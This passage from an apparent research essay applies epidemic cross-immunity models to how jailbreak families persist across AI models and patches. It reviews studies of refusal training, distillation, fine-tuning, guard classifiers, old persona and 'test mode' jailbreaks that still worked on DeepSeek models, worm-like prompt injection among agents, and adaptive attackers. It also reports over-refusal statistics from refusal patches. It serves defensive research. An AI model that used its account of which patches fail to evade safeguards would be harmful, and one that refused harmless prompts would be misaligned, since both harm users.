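| Harmless prompt | Before refusal training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Much less specific | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training included harmless answers, the model also refused similar prompts, but less often as distance increased. The refusal rate fell slowly at first and then more steeply, like the curve that lets cross-immunity space strains apart in Adams and Sasaki's model. When the training consisted only of refusals, the model refused almost everything, and distance hardly mattered. An overcautious patch can therefore hide a decline in K that a more precise patch would show.

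The last rewording also dropped details from the prompt, and the vaguer wording may have made the model more willing to answer. These refusals are also mistakes, whereas a jailbreak still contains a harmful request that the model could recognize, so protection against jailbreaks might fade faster or slower.

Xue and colleagues also measured the distance between prompts by comparing a model's internal representations of them. The harmless test prompts that a trained Llama 2 model refused were closer to the prompts derived from its training data than those it answered. This distance may therefore predict a patch's reach better than the number of changed words does. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with jailbreaks and test both measures on the same variants.

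Experiments on attacks related to jailbreaks give little sign that detection declines from one attack family to another. *BASIS* (2026) examines prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. A classifier that read Qwen3-8B's internal attention patterns, trained on any one of six types of injection, separated all six from clean text perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions when the attempts came from families missing from its training data. Nearly every score was perfect, so both tests may have been too easy to show whether differences between families matter. They also measured detection, which differs from making a model refuse an attack.

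Conversation structure is another possible kind of distance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, attributes the continued success of multi-turn attacks partly to safety data consisting mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. If so, a patch trained on single prompts might protect poorly against the same request spread over a conversation, even if the wording and underlying weakness stayed the same.

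The clearest evidence that K declines with distance between jailbreaks is still the difference between optimized strings and human-written prompts in the experiment by Obidov and colleagues. There the distance is a difference in type, with no measured scale, and K fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. The models by Yan and Williams and their colleagues assume that protection eventually fades to nothing. For patches like these, a better formula would include a general level of protection, g, that applies at any distance:

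K = g + (1 − g) × exp(−distance/d)

If g is 0.85, a variant that escapes all the similarity-based protection still succeeds at only 15% of its original rate. Rewording would help an attacker much less than it does in the original models, unless the new wording also weakened the general protection, as the adaptive attacks did.

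## How patches spread through shared training lineages

The K values above describe models that a developer patched directly. A jailbreak family can survive if that protection fails to reach other models, so a model of persistence also needs to include the four main ways patches spread between them.

| Route | When the protection arrives | Models it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing safety data | When the developer trains its next model, often months later | Models already in use, and those of developers without the data |
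| Distillation from a patched teacher | When someone trains the student | Students trained before the patch |
| Fine-tuning a patched parent | At once, for new copies | Copies made before the patch |
| A guard classifier shared by several models | When the operator updates the guard, possibly within a day | Any model that runs without the guard |

None of these routes reaches an open-weight copy that someone has already downloaded, because the developer can't recall it. Jailbreaks matter less on these copies, though, because anyone who controls a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether, as *State of Jailbreaks* points out. The copies may matter more for developing prompts to use against related models that are still online.

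### Safety data from the previous generation

Developers sometimes train a new model on refusals that an older one wrote. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested how well this works. They took harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered with a jailbreak added. They then trained the model to refuse the jailbroken versions too, using 830 to 1,330 examples.

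One version of the training used the model's own refusals of the plain requests, which the researchers call fresh data. The other used refusals from the previous generation, which was Gemma 2 for the two Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows each model's attack success rate on ClearHarm, a jailbreak test, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered.

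| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no extra training | 88.8% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Attack success, old refusals | 3.9% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Attack success, fresh refusals | 33.7% | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered, no extra training | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Harmless prompts answered, old refusals | 81.9% | 69.9% | 87.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered, fresh refusals | 92.4% | 89.4% | 73.1% |

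The old refusals gave K values of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.83, so most of the protection carried over from one generation to the next. But the test included both jailbreaks from the training data and new ones, so these values combine direct protection with cross-immunity.

Fresh refusals worked better on Gemini, and old ones worked better on both Gemma models. In all three cases, the training that blocked more jailbreaks also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, so the differences may come from how strongly each training run pushed the model to refuse rather than from the age of the data. On a second set of jailbreaks, old and fresh refusals differed by less than two points on the Gemma models, while Gemini again did better with fresh ones (8.4% against 13.9%).

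Models trained on old data scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on a general knowledge test than models trained on fresh data. Irpan and colleagues also point out that a developer's rules may change, in which case training on old refusals would give the new model an outdated policy.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) followed this up by comparing training on a fixed set of refusals with a method that keeps generating new answers as the model changes and corrects those. Both methods used 100 harmful requests, with jailbroken versions of each, on three open-weight models.

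Against a fixed set of new jailbreaks, the two methods were about equally good. Attack success fell from between 32% and 38% to at most 4% with the fixed refusals and at most 1% with the newer method. The researchers then trained an attacker specifically against each model. It succeeded on 12% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B after training on fixed refusals, compared with 0% and 1% after the newer method. Without either defense, it succeeded 97% of the time on average across the three models. (The paper's abstract gives the fixed refusals an average defense rate of 87%, which doesn't match these per-model results.)

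The fixed refusals also damaged one model, gpt-oss-20b, so badly that it scored below 10% on three tests of general ability. But each model wrote its own fixed refusals, so the follow-up doesn't test inheritance from an older generation. It suggests more generally that any stored set of refusals protects less well once attackers adapt to it.

Safety data can also pass between companies when it is public, as with the datasets in the Tülu 3 recipe. Each company then applies the same patch on its own release schedule.

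### Distillation from a safer teacher

A student model doesn't necessarily become safer by copying a safe teacher's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts, and all three students gave them more often.

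The share of unsafe answers rose for all three students, from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, though the Llama change could be chance. The students also lost about 5 to 8 points on a math test.

About a third of the teacher's answers were borderline cases, such as careful discussions of sensitive subjects where refusing would have been simpler. Removing these answers from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students may have learned to engage with such prompts without learning where the teacher stopped. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the narrow training made the students forget some of their original safety training.

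Distillation worked better in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned from analyses of attacks written by teacher models. Analyses by larger models reduced attack success much more than the student's own. The best teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, even though a jailbreak for that model was circulating on social media. The student probably benefited from the quality of the teacher's reasoning about attacks, and the teacher didn't need to be immune to them. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some large teachers suited particular students poorly.

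Most distillation aims to teach useful skills, and patches could be lost in the process. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks weakened refusals the student models already had.

A teacher model's weakness can also pass to a student through harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a model's refusals by altering its internal activity as it answered 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained an unaltered copy of the same model on those answers. With Qwen2.5, the strongest setting raised the teacher's rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 92%. The student's rate reached 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher, so the student's increase was about 61% of the teacher's.

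Llama 2 resisted for longer, with its student giving unsafe answers only 5% of the time when the teacher's rate was 45%, but 25% when the teacher's rate reached 94%. König and colleagues only tested weakened teachers, so we don't know whether a patch that strengthens refusals would pass through harmless data in the same way.

### Fine-tuning a patched parent

A company that fine-tunes a patched model starts with all of the parent's protection but can unintentionally lose much of it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with models that had a 0% attack success rate and fine-tuned them on harmless examples. Attack success rose above 52% even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training.

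Public copies seem to lose less on average. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight relatives of the chat model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on five sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The relatives' safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the chat model's. That average includes the base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Excluding the base model, the average loss was 3.1 points. Results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6.

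Han and Takahashi also tried to restore the lost protection. They compared the chat model's internal activity on different kinds of prompts and used the difference to derive a small weight change that strengthens refusals. They then added this change to every relative without retraining. Safety scores rose by 8.5 points on average, which more than made up for the loss.

A developer could therefore issue a patch for existing fine-tuned copies, provided they share a parent. But each copy's owner would have to install it, and four small base models alone had about 2,700 listed derivatives. The patch also had a worse balance of benefits and side effects on a family of Qwen models, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it. Even a fully restored copy could have weaknesses its parent already had, like those in the earlier transfer tests.

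### Guard classifiers and the patch cycle

A guard classifier avoids most of these losses because nothing has to be copied into the model's weights. If one company runs five models behind the same guard, a single update covers all five. The guard may still protect some models better than others, since a powerful model might decode a cipher that the guard can't.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. The developer collects jailbreaks from its output classifier, the internet and people who report them for a reward, then retrains both the main model and its guards on them every 24 hours. The 24-hour cycle is an assumption about what a developer could do, and real companies may be slower. The plan also allows a month for larger corrections if the overall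 risk starts to rise.

Under daily patching, someone who finds a jailbreak may get only a few useful answers before it stops working. But the developer has to notice the jailbreak before patching it. If updates come at regular intervals and each one works, a variant lasts on average for the time the developer takes to notice it plus half the interval between updates.

| Time until the developer notices | Average lifetime, monthly updates | Average lifetime, daily updates |
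|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 17 days | 2.5 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 90.5 days |

Faster patching makes a large difference for publicly posted prompts but very little for private ones. It also shortens the time a variant works, though not necessarily the time its family persists. If attackers can reword a prompt in an hour and the patch covers only close copies, daily patching still leaves them with a working variant most of the time.

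Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the patch cycle by making several edited versions of each jailbreak that testers find and giving each version to a different tester. A developer could use the same versions to measure cross-immunity by patching against one and checking whether the others still work.

### Defenses shared between similar models

Helm and colleagues studied which models can usefully share a defense, using 82 models from 24 providers. Each defense was a single example of an attack and a refusal, which they placed in the model's context before the user's prompt without changing any weights. For each of 23 source models, they found the best of 220 such examples and then tried it on other models.

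The researchers measured how similar two models were by comparing their answers to the same prompts. Defenses worked less well as this behavioral distance grew. They then compared two ways of choosing a source for each of 30 target models:

| Source of the defense | Drop in attack success, keyword judge | Drop in attack success, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the most similar behavior | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
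| Random model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

Choosing defenses by behavior was better by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.004) under the keyword judge, which only checks for stock refusal phrases, but by only 0.9 points (p = 0.04) under a language model judge. Under the keyword judge, a defense from the same provider did no better than one from a randomly chosen source. A shared developer is therefore a poor predictor of which defenses transfer, as it was for jailbreaks.

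Defenses from three source models gave 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23 when scored by the keyword judge, and 99% when scored by the language-model judge. Helm and colleagues could make this comparison on only 15 target models, but it suggests that a model of jailbreak persistence might need only a few groups of similar systems.

The main weakness is that the defenses made models refuse much more in general. When the source models used their own best defenses, the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the keyword judge. On held-out attacks, attack success fell by about as much as unnecessary refusals rose. Much of what passed between models may therefore have been a general tendency to refuse. Patches that change a model's weights might also spread differently.

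### Uneven protection

A patch can spread only if a developer makes and uses it. In the *State of Jailbreaks* talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute compared how long the institute's team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model, because a publicly known attack still worked on it, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

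Protection also varied within a single model. The team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gap to companies' dedicated work on a few dangerous subjects. A jailbreak family could therefore stop working on one subject but still work on others in the same model, without any rewording. A tester who used only biology requests would wrongly conclude that the developer had blocked the whole family.

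Breaking the latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies credits most of the improvement to targeted effort, such as guard classifiers and extra training. These times are rough because they depend on one team's skill and the attacks it already knew. They also predate the July 2026 test in which FAR.AI's experts found no universal jailbreaks for two of the flagship models.

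### Old jailbreaks on DeepSeek's models

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, security researchers reported that it was vulnerable to jailbreaks that other companies had already blocked. In the clearest case, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*, the security firm Kela found that two jailbreaks that give the chatbot an unrestricted persona worked on R1, although OpenAI had patched them in ChatGPT. Evil-persona jailbreaks then worked on Qwen 2.5-VL, a new model from Alibaba. The article gives no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the jailbreaks were.

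Other reports from the same weeks show that R1 was weak, but they don't show that the methods had stopped working on other models. Palo Alto Networks broke R1 with a method that had succeeded 65% of the time on eight other models a few months earlier. In a test covered by Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked R1 automatically with 50 harmful requests, and it answered all of them. SecurityWeek reported that the attack succeeded 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time on the other models, so at least one competitor did almost as badly as R1.

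Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods, including distillation, may have weakened R1's safeguards. Cisco's test can't confirm this, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways. DeepSeek may instead have put less work into blocking jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's R1 remained vulnerable after an update. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government assessment from September 2025, found that the updated model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, adding many copies that the company can't patch.

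In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every plainly worded harmful request. They also tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses the pretense that the model is in an unrestricted test mode. It worked every time on the new model, with no change to its wording.

Here a single variant persisted from one generation to the next, so cross-immunity can't explain why it persisted. The test also used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked the prompt with a filter.

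## Where random mixing and fixed immunity fail

The testers who broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose a prompt that already worked on an earlier DeepSeek model. The basic epidemic model doesn't account for that kind of choice, because it assumes that hosts meet at random and that new infections appear at a rate proportional to S times I. Many models built on it also treat immunity as fixed once a host has it. Jailbreaks violate both assumptions, and either violation can make cross-immunity look stronger or weaker than it is.

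### Attackers choose their targets

People stop using a prompt on models where it fails and keep using it on models where it works. This habit can distort any estimate of cross-immunity based on ordinary use.

For example, suppose variant A succeeds 60% of the time on two systems, and people make 100 attempts a week on each. The first system's developer then patches it against a related variant, and the patch also cuts A's success rate there to 20%. Most users notice and switch, so the first system now gets 20 attempts a week and the second gets 180.

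| What a researcher compares | Before the patch | After the patch | Apparent K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the first system | 60% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Number of successes on the first system | 60 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Success rate across both systems | 60% | 56% | 0.07 |

Only the first row gives the true cross-immunity. Counting successes overstates it because people made fewer attempts after the patch. Pooling the systems hides it because people moved to systems without the patch. A tester can avoid both errors by making the same number of attempts on each system before and after the patch.

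A model of spread can allow for uneven contact by giving busy hosts more weight. *Understanding Social Contagion in Adoption Processes Using Dynamic Social Networks* does this for people adopting a new product. If a fraction Pₖ of hosts have k contacts each, and a fraction xₖ of those hosts are infected, the chance that a contact leads to an infected host is

Θ = Σ kPₖxₖ / ⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts. If infection leaves no immunity, hosts with k contacts then follow

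dxₖ/dt = βk(1 − xₖ)Θ − γxₖ

and R0 becomes (β/γ) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Squaring k gives busy hosts extra weight because they both catch and pass on more infections.

For jailbreaks, k would measure how much people use a system to test prompts and find ones worth trying on other systems. Suppose β/γ is 0.3, a tenth of systems have 11 contacts each, and the rest have one. The average is two, so a model that gave every system two contacts would have an R0 of 0.6 and predict that the family dies out. Accounting for the uneven contacts raises R0 to 1.95, so the family persists.

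Simulations in *Reconstructing contact network structure and cross-immunity patterns from multiple infection histories* also produced larger epidemics on networks with very uneven contacts and little clustering than on clustered networks with a similar average number of contacts.

Cross-immunity still lowers R0 in the repaired model, but its effect depends heavily on which systems are patched. In the example, a patch that gave 50% protection on the busy systems would cut R0 to 1.04, while complete protection on all the quiet systems would leave it at about 1.8.

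People also copy what is already popular. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* separates simple contagion, where a single contact can be enough for someone to adopt a behavior, from a threshold process, where they adopt it only after a certain fraction of their contacts have.

One way to add popularity to the replicator equation is to make new copies of a variant proportional to its fitness times the square of its share, rather than its fitness times its share. Suppose an old variant has fitness 0.6 and 70% of all copies, and a new one has fitness 1 and the other 30%. Under the ordinary rule, the old variant gets 58% of new copies, so its share falls. Under the squared rule it gets 77%, so its share rises. A researcher who inferred fitness from this rise would wrongly conclude that the old variant was better at getting past patches. Cross-immunity still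 affects fitness, but at these shares it would have to push the old variant's fitness below about 0.43 before that variant lost share.

### The same weakness, found twice

Every infection in an epidemic comes from another infection, but a jailbreak can appear without being derived from an earlier one, because two people who study the same model may find the same weakness. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports that an automated search found expert and teaching roles resembling persona jailbreaks that people had already documented. The search may not have been fully independent, since a language model's training data can include descriptions of old jailbreaks.

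Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010) handle this in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* by adding a constant rate of spontaneous infection to a model without immunity. For a jailbreak family, the resulting equation is the same as the one for the archive of old prompts, except that a is now the rate at which people rediscover the weakness on their own. As before, c is the rate of copying between systems and e is the rate of blocking.

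Spontaneous infection removes the threshold for persistence, so the family settles at some level above zero however low c is. Leaving a out of the model biases the estimate of copying upward. With the earlier values of c = 0.1, a = 0.02 and e = 0.2 a month, the family settles at about 15% of systems. A researcher who assumed that every case came from copying would need c = 0.235 to explain that level. They would estimate R0 at 1.17 instead of 0.5 and expect the family to disappear if copying fell by 15%. But the family would remain on 9% of systems even if all copying stopped.

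Hill and colleagues separated the two rates using the Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town and recorded their social ties. They estimated that people became obese spontaneously at a rate of about 2% a year, and that transmission added half a percentage point to that rate for each obese contact. A similar study of jailbreaks would compare people who had seen a prompt with people who had not, which would be difficult because much of the sharing is private.

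Similar prompts in connected communities wouldn't prove that the prompts spread between them. Hill and colleagues point out that infected people can cluster because they share an environment or chose similar friends. Users of the same chatbot share an environment in a strong sense, since they can all exploit the same weaknesses.

Cross-immunity still matters after this correction, but only on patched systems. If existing patches stopped 90% of arrivals, whether copied or rediscovered, the family in the example would fall from 15% of systems to about 1%. On unpatched systems, rediscovery keeps a family going regardless of the cross-immunity between its variants.

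### Attacks that pass between AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files. Agents read one another's output, so an attack hidden in one agent's message can take over the next agent and make it send the attack on. Of all attacks on language models, this is the closest to literal contagion. An agent can also store the attack in its memory or settings, so that it stays infected between conversations and leaves the susceptible group, as a sick person does. These attacks aren't always jailbreaks, because the agent may never receive a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

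Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, projected how such an attack would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed a uniform network in which each agent has five contacts per cycle and operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle. Under these assumptions, about 95% of agents are infected in the long run, even with the most resistant of the five language models tested.

The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. When Zhang and colleagues raised the clean-up rate to 50%, the figure for that model fell to 37%. With two contacts per cycle instead of five, their formula would then predict that the attack dies out.

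Assuming a uniform network is a separate problem, because measured spread is very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments in which the three agents that spread the attack most had directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. The reproduction number later fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained, and total infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

Uneven spread makes the outcome of a single infection harder to predict. If each infection causes two more on average and every agent is equally likely to pass it on, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 20% of the time. If spread is as uneven as it was for COVID-19 (a dispersion parameter of 0.3), such an outbreak dies out about 74% of the time. The outbreaks that survive tend to include an agent that infects many others.

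Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested how much an attacker's position matters. They simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed the recorded behavior of four language models. The agents had already settled on one of two words, and a minority of committed agents always used the other. On the most uneven network, the committed agents could overturn the convention with a median of 3% of the population if they held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% in random positions and 35% in the least-connected ones.

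For most of the language models, agents on a network were also easier to tip than agents who could all interact with one another. Assuming random mixing can therefore make a population look safer than it is. It can also make change look too fast, since the sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long to reach their initial agreement on a word.

These percentages don't apply directly to infections, because a convention changes when enough agents push for the same change, whereas one infected agent can start an outbreak. But the results suggest that knowing each agent has five contacts isn't enough to predict how vulnerable a population is.

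The repair is to give each agent its own probability of infection, pᵢ, and to write down who reads whose messages:

dpᵢ/dt = β(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ − γpᵢ

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a spread model with an explicit network to groups of five agents, connected in a star, in a chain or all to each other. The model could reproduce the average curves, but a few rounds of data from five agents are weak evidence of how thousands would behave.

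In the projection by Zhang and colleagues, a cleaned agent gains no immunity, so the same attack can infect it again and cross-immunity has no role. If operators also patched the agents they cleaned, cross-immunity would determine whether a reworded attack could infect them again. Multi-strain epidemic models would need fewer changes for these infections than for jailbreaks that people type into a chatbot.

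### When refusal is a matter of chance

Epidemic models usually classify hosts as immune or susceptible. A language model is rarely either, because its output is partly random and it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

As a result, the measured value of K depends on how often the attacker tries. In the next table, a patch against a related variant cuts a jailbreak's success from 10% to 1% per attempt.

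| Attempts | Chance of success before the patch | Chance of success after the patch | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If half of all requests had a 2% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 43% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts. For a given average, assuming equal chances always gives the highest result.

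*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured this variation by making many small random changes to harmful prompts and sampling repeated answers from five small open-weight models. In the statistical model fitted to the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct results, a typical prompt succeeded on about 1.2% of attempts, a prompt one standard deviation easier on about 7%, and a prompt one standard deviation harder on about 0.2%. After 100 attempts, the easier prompt would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, while the harder one would have a 19% chance of having done so. Biroli chose the size of the random changes to produce success rates of a few percent, so the spread between prompts is more informative than the overall rate.

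A leaky vaccine gives everyone who receives it partial protection at each exposure, unlike the all-or-nothing protection described earlier. In *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) simulated both types with 60% efficacy, vaccinating half the population before an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5. The epidemic eventually infected 63% of the population when the vaccine was leaky, 50% when it was all-or-nothing, and 90% when there was no vaccine.

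Both epidemics started with the same reproduction number, 1.75, so no one could have distinguished the two vaccines using early data. The epidemics diverged later because people with leaky protection remained at risk each time they met an infected person.

A model that refuses with some probability resembles a leaky vaccine, while a filter that always catches certain wordings is closer to an all-or-nothing vaccine. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, explains that leaky protection does less for people with many exposures, which biases estimates that assume one level of protection for everyone. A K value estimated from casual users, who try once or twice, would overstate protection against someone who tries hundreds of times.

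The repaired model replaces the categories of immune and susceptible systems with a distribution of success rates per attempt. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* lists several such distributions, including one that gives every vaccinated person a different level of protection. In this model, cross-immunity increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the table's example, the patch raises the number needed for an even chance of success from 7 to 69. An attacker with unlimited attempts can still succeed, but the attack takes longer and gives the developer more chances to notice it.

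### Protection that fades or leaves with the old model

A patch can also stop working even if the jailbreak stays the same. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that later fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, although fine-tuning on harmless data alone had a limited effect. Harmless data had a much larger effect in an experiment described earlier, so the loss of refusals evidently varies with the model and the data.

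A new release removes protection in a different way, by replacing the host. In an equation for the fraction u of systems vulnerable to a family, both effects add to the rate at which protection disappears:

du/dt = [ω + ν(1 − h)](1 − u) − ρu

Protected systems lose their protection through fine-tuning at rate ω. Developers patch vulnerable systems at rate ρ and replace systems at rate ν. Each replacement inherits its predecessor's protection with probability h.

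In the earlier example, systems were replaced yearly, inherited no protection and took a month to patch, which left one in 13 vulnerable at any time. If replacements inherited protection 90% of the time, the figure would be one in 121. Adding a 2% monthly loss of protection from fine-tuning would raise it to about one in 36. Inheritance therefore greatly reduces vulnerability, although fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit.

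A researcher using a model with fixed immunity would attribute all of these vulnerable systems to variants that had escaped a patch. The two-strain model in *Epidemic cycling in a multi-strain SIRS epidemic network model* uses a single waning rate for both hosts that lose immunity and strains that change enough to escape it. A researcher who fitted such a rate to jailbreak data could make the opposite error and mistake escape for fading protection. *Demographic buffering* notes that both processes supply new susceptible hosts, and leaves their relative contributions to future work.

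Cross-immunity isn't needed to explain why an old prompt works again in its original wording, but it does affect how well an inherited patch protects a new release, which may face variants that its predecessor didn't. It can also change the timing of outbreaks. In *Epidemic cycling in a multi-strain SIRS epidemic network model*, the two strains alternated when there was no cross-immunity and rose and fell together when it was complete. Partial cross-immunity made cycles possible under a wider range of conditions. However, ecological interference caused some of the alternation, and it doesn't happen between jailbreaks inside a language model.

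### Attackers who adapt to the patch

The fixed detector in the JAILBREAKSOVERTIME study missed more jailbreaks as prompts changed over nine months, but the people writing those prompts weren't trying to beat that detector. A deliberate attacker studies a patch and looks for what it doesn't cover.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) alternated between improving an automated attacker and improving a guard classifier. The attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, and the guard trained on the attacks at each stage. An attack counted as a success if the guard labeled a harmful prompt safe. Attackers with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage, while later guards resisted earlier attackers better. A patch that works against current attacks can therefore look much weaker against later ones.

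Qi and colleagues also tested the guards on attack families left out of training. The first guard let through 54% of these attacks. The table compares this starting rate with the rates at the end of three kinds of training.

| How the attacker changed during training | Success of unseen families at the end | K |
|---|---|---|
| It kept its original 50 strategies | 49% | 0.09 |
| It gained strategies but did not adjust them to the current guard | 38% | 0.30 |
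| It gained strategies and adjusted them to the current guard | 26% | 0.52 |

Training against a changing attacker gave the guard much broader protection than more training against the same strategies. Overcaution probably explains little of this, because the final guard let through nearly all ordinary harmless prompts and handled suspicious-looking harmless prompts better than the other guards tested. About a quarter of attacks from unseen families still got through.

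Variety among the attackers also seems to matter. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained populations of four attackers and four defenders against each other, mainly to find security flaws in code. They report that a single attacker and defender tend to settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much. Applied to jailbreaks, the population method cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, a K of 0.87. WildGuard, a guard trained on a fixed dataset, cut it to 8.9%, a K of 0.75.

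Pahwa and colleagues warn that a defender's training score keeps rising after its opponent stops improving, so they measured progress against outside attackers and older opponents. The same caution applies to a company that tests each patch only against the jailbreaks that prompted it.

A model of spread can represent adaptation by letting the mutation rate depend on success. In the version of the mutation equation that separates rewriting from copying, the rate at which people turn variant i into variant j could be

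mᵢⱼ = m(1 − aᵢ)aⱼ,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two variants' success rates and m sets the overall speed. People then abandon variants that fail and move toward variants that work. The formula assumes that they can find the working variants, so it suits attackers who can test many prompts cheaply.

Suppose variant i works 80% of the time and variant j works 60% of the time. A patch that cuts i to 10% and leaves j unchanged makes attackers switch from i to j 4.5 times as fast. If the patch also cuts j to 6%, they switch at less than half the original rate. Cross-immunity has more influence here than in any of the other repaired models because it determines whether attackers have another working variant to switch to after a patch.

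K values measured with old prompts would overstate this influence, because patches protected less well against tailored attacks in the experiments by Obidov and colleagues. The attackers in these training experiments also had to stay effective against the defenders they faced. Someone who only wants an answer can instead use an old prompt on a weaker system, so adaptation matters most when the attacker needs one particular model.

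## Testing cross-immunity against rival explanations

Since a jailbreak family can persist either by escaping patches or by moving to weaker systems, researchers need results that the competing explanations predict differently. There are five main candidates:

- Cross-immunity: a patch's protection fades with distance, so attackers move to members of the family that it barely reaches.
- Narrow patches: a patch stops its target and near-copies but leaves the rest of the family alone, so attackers hardly have to change anything.
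- A shared weakness: the family exploits something that patches never remove, either in a base model that several products share or in the way all assistants learn to follow instructions.
- Unpatched models: companies keep releasing systems without protection, and old prompts work on those.
- Rediscovery: people or programs find the same weakness again without seeing earlier prompts.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Narrow patches amount to cross-immunity with a very short range, so those two explanations differ in degree.

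### The case for a shared weakness

The shared-weakness explanation goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that refusal becomes unlikely. Role-play works partly in this way. The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs, such as encoded requests, that it never learned to refuse.

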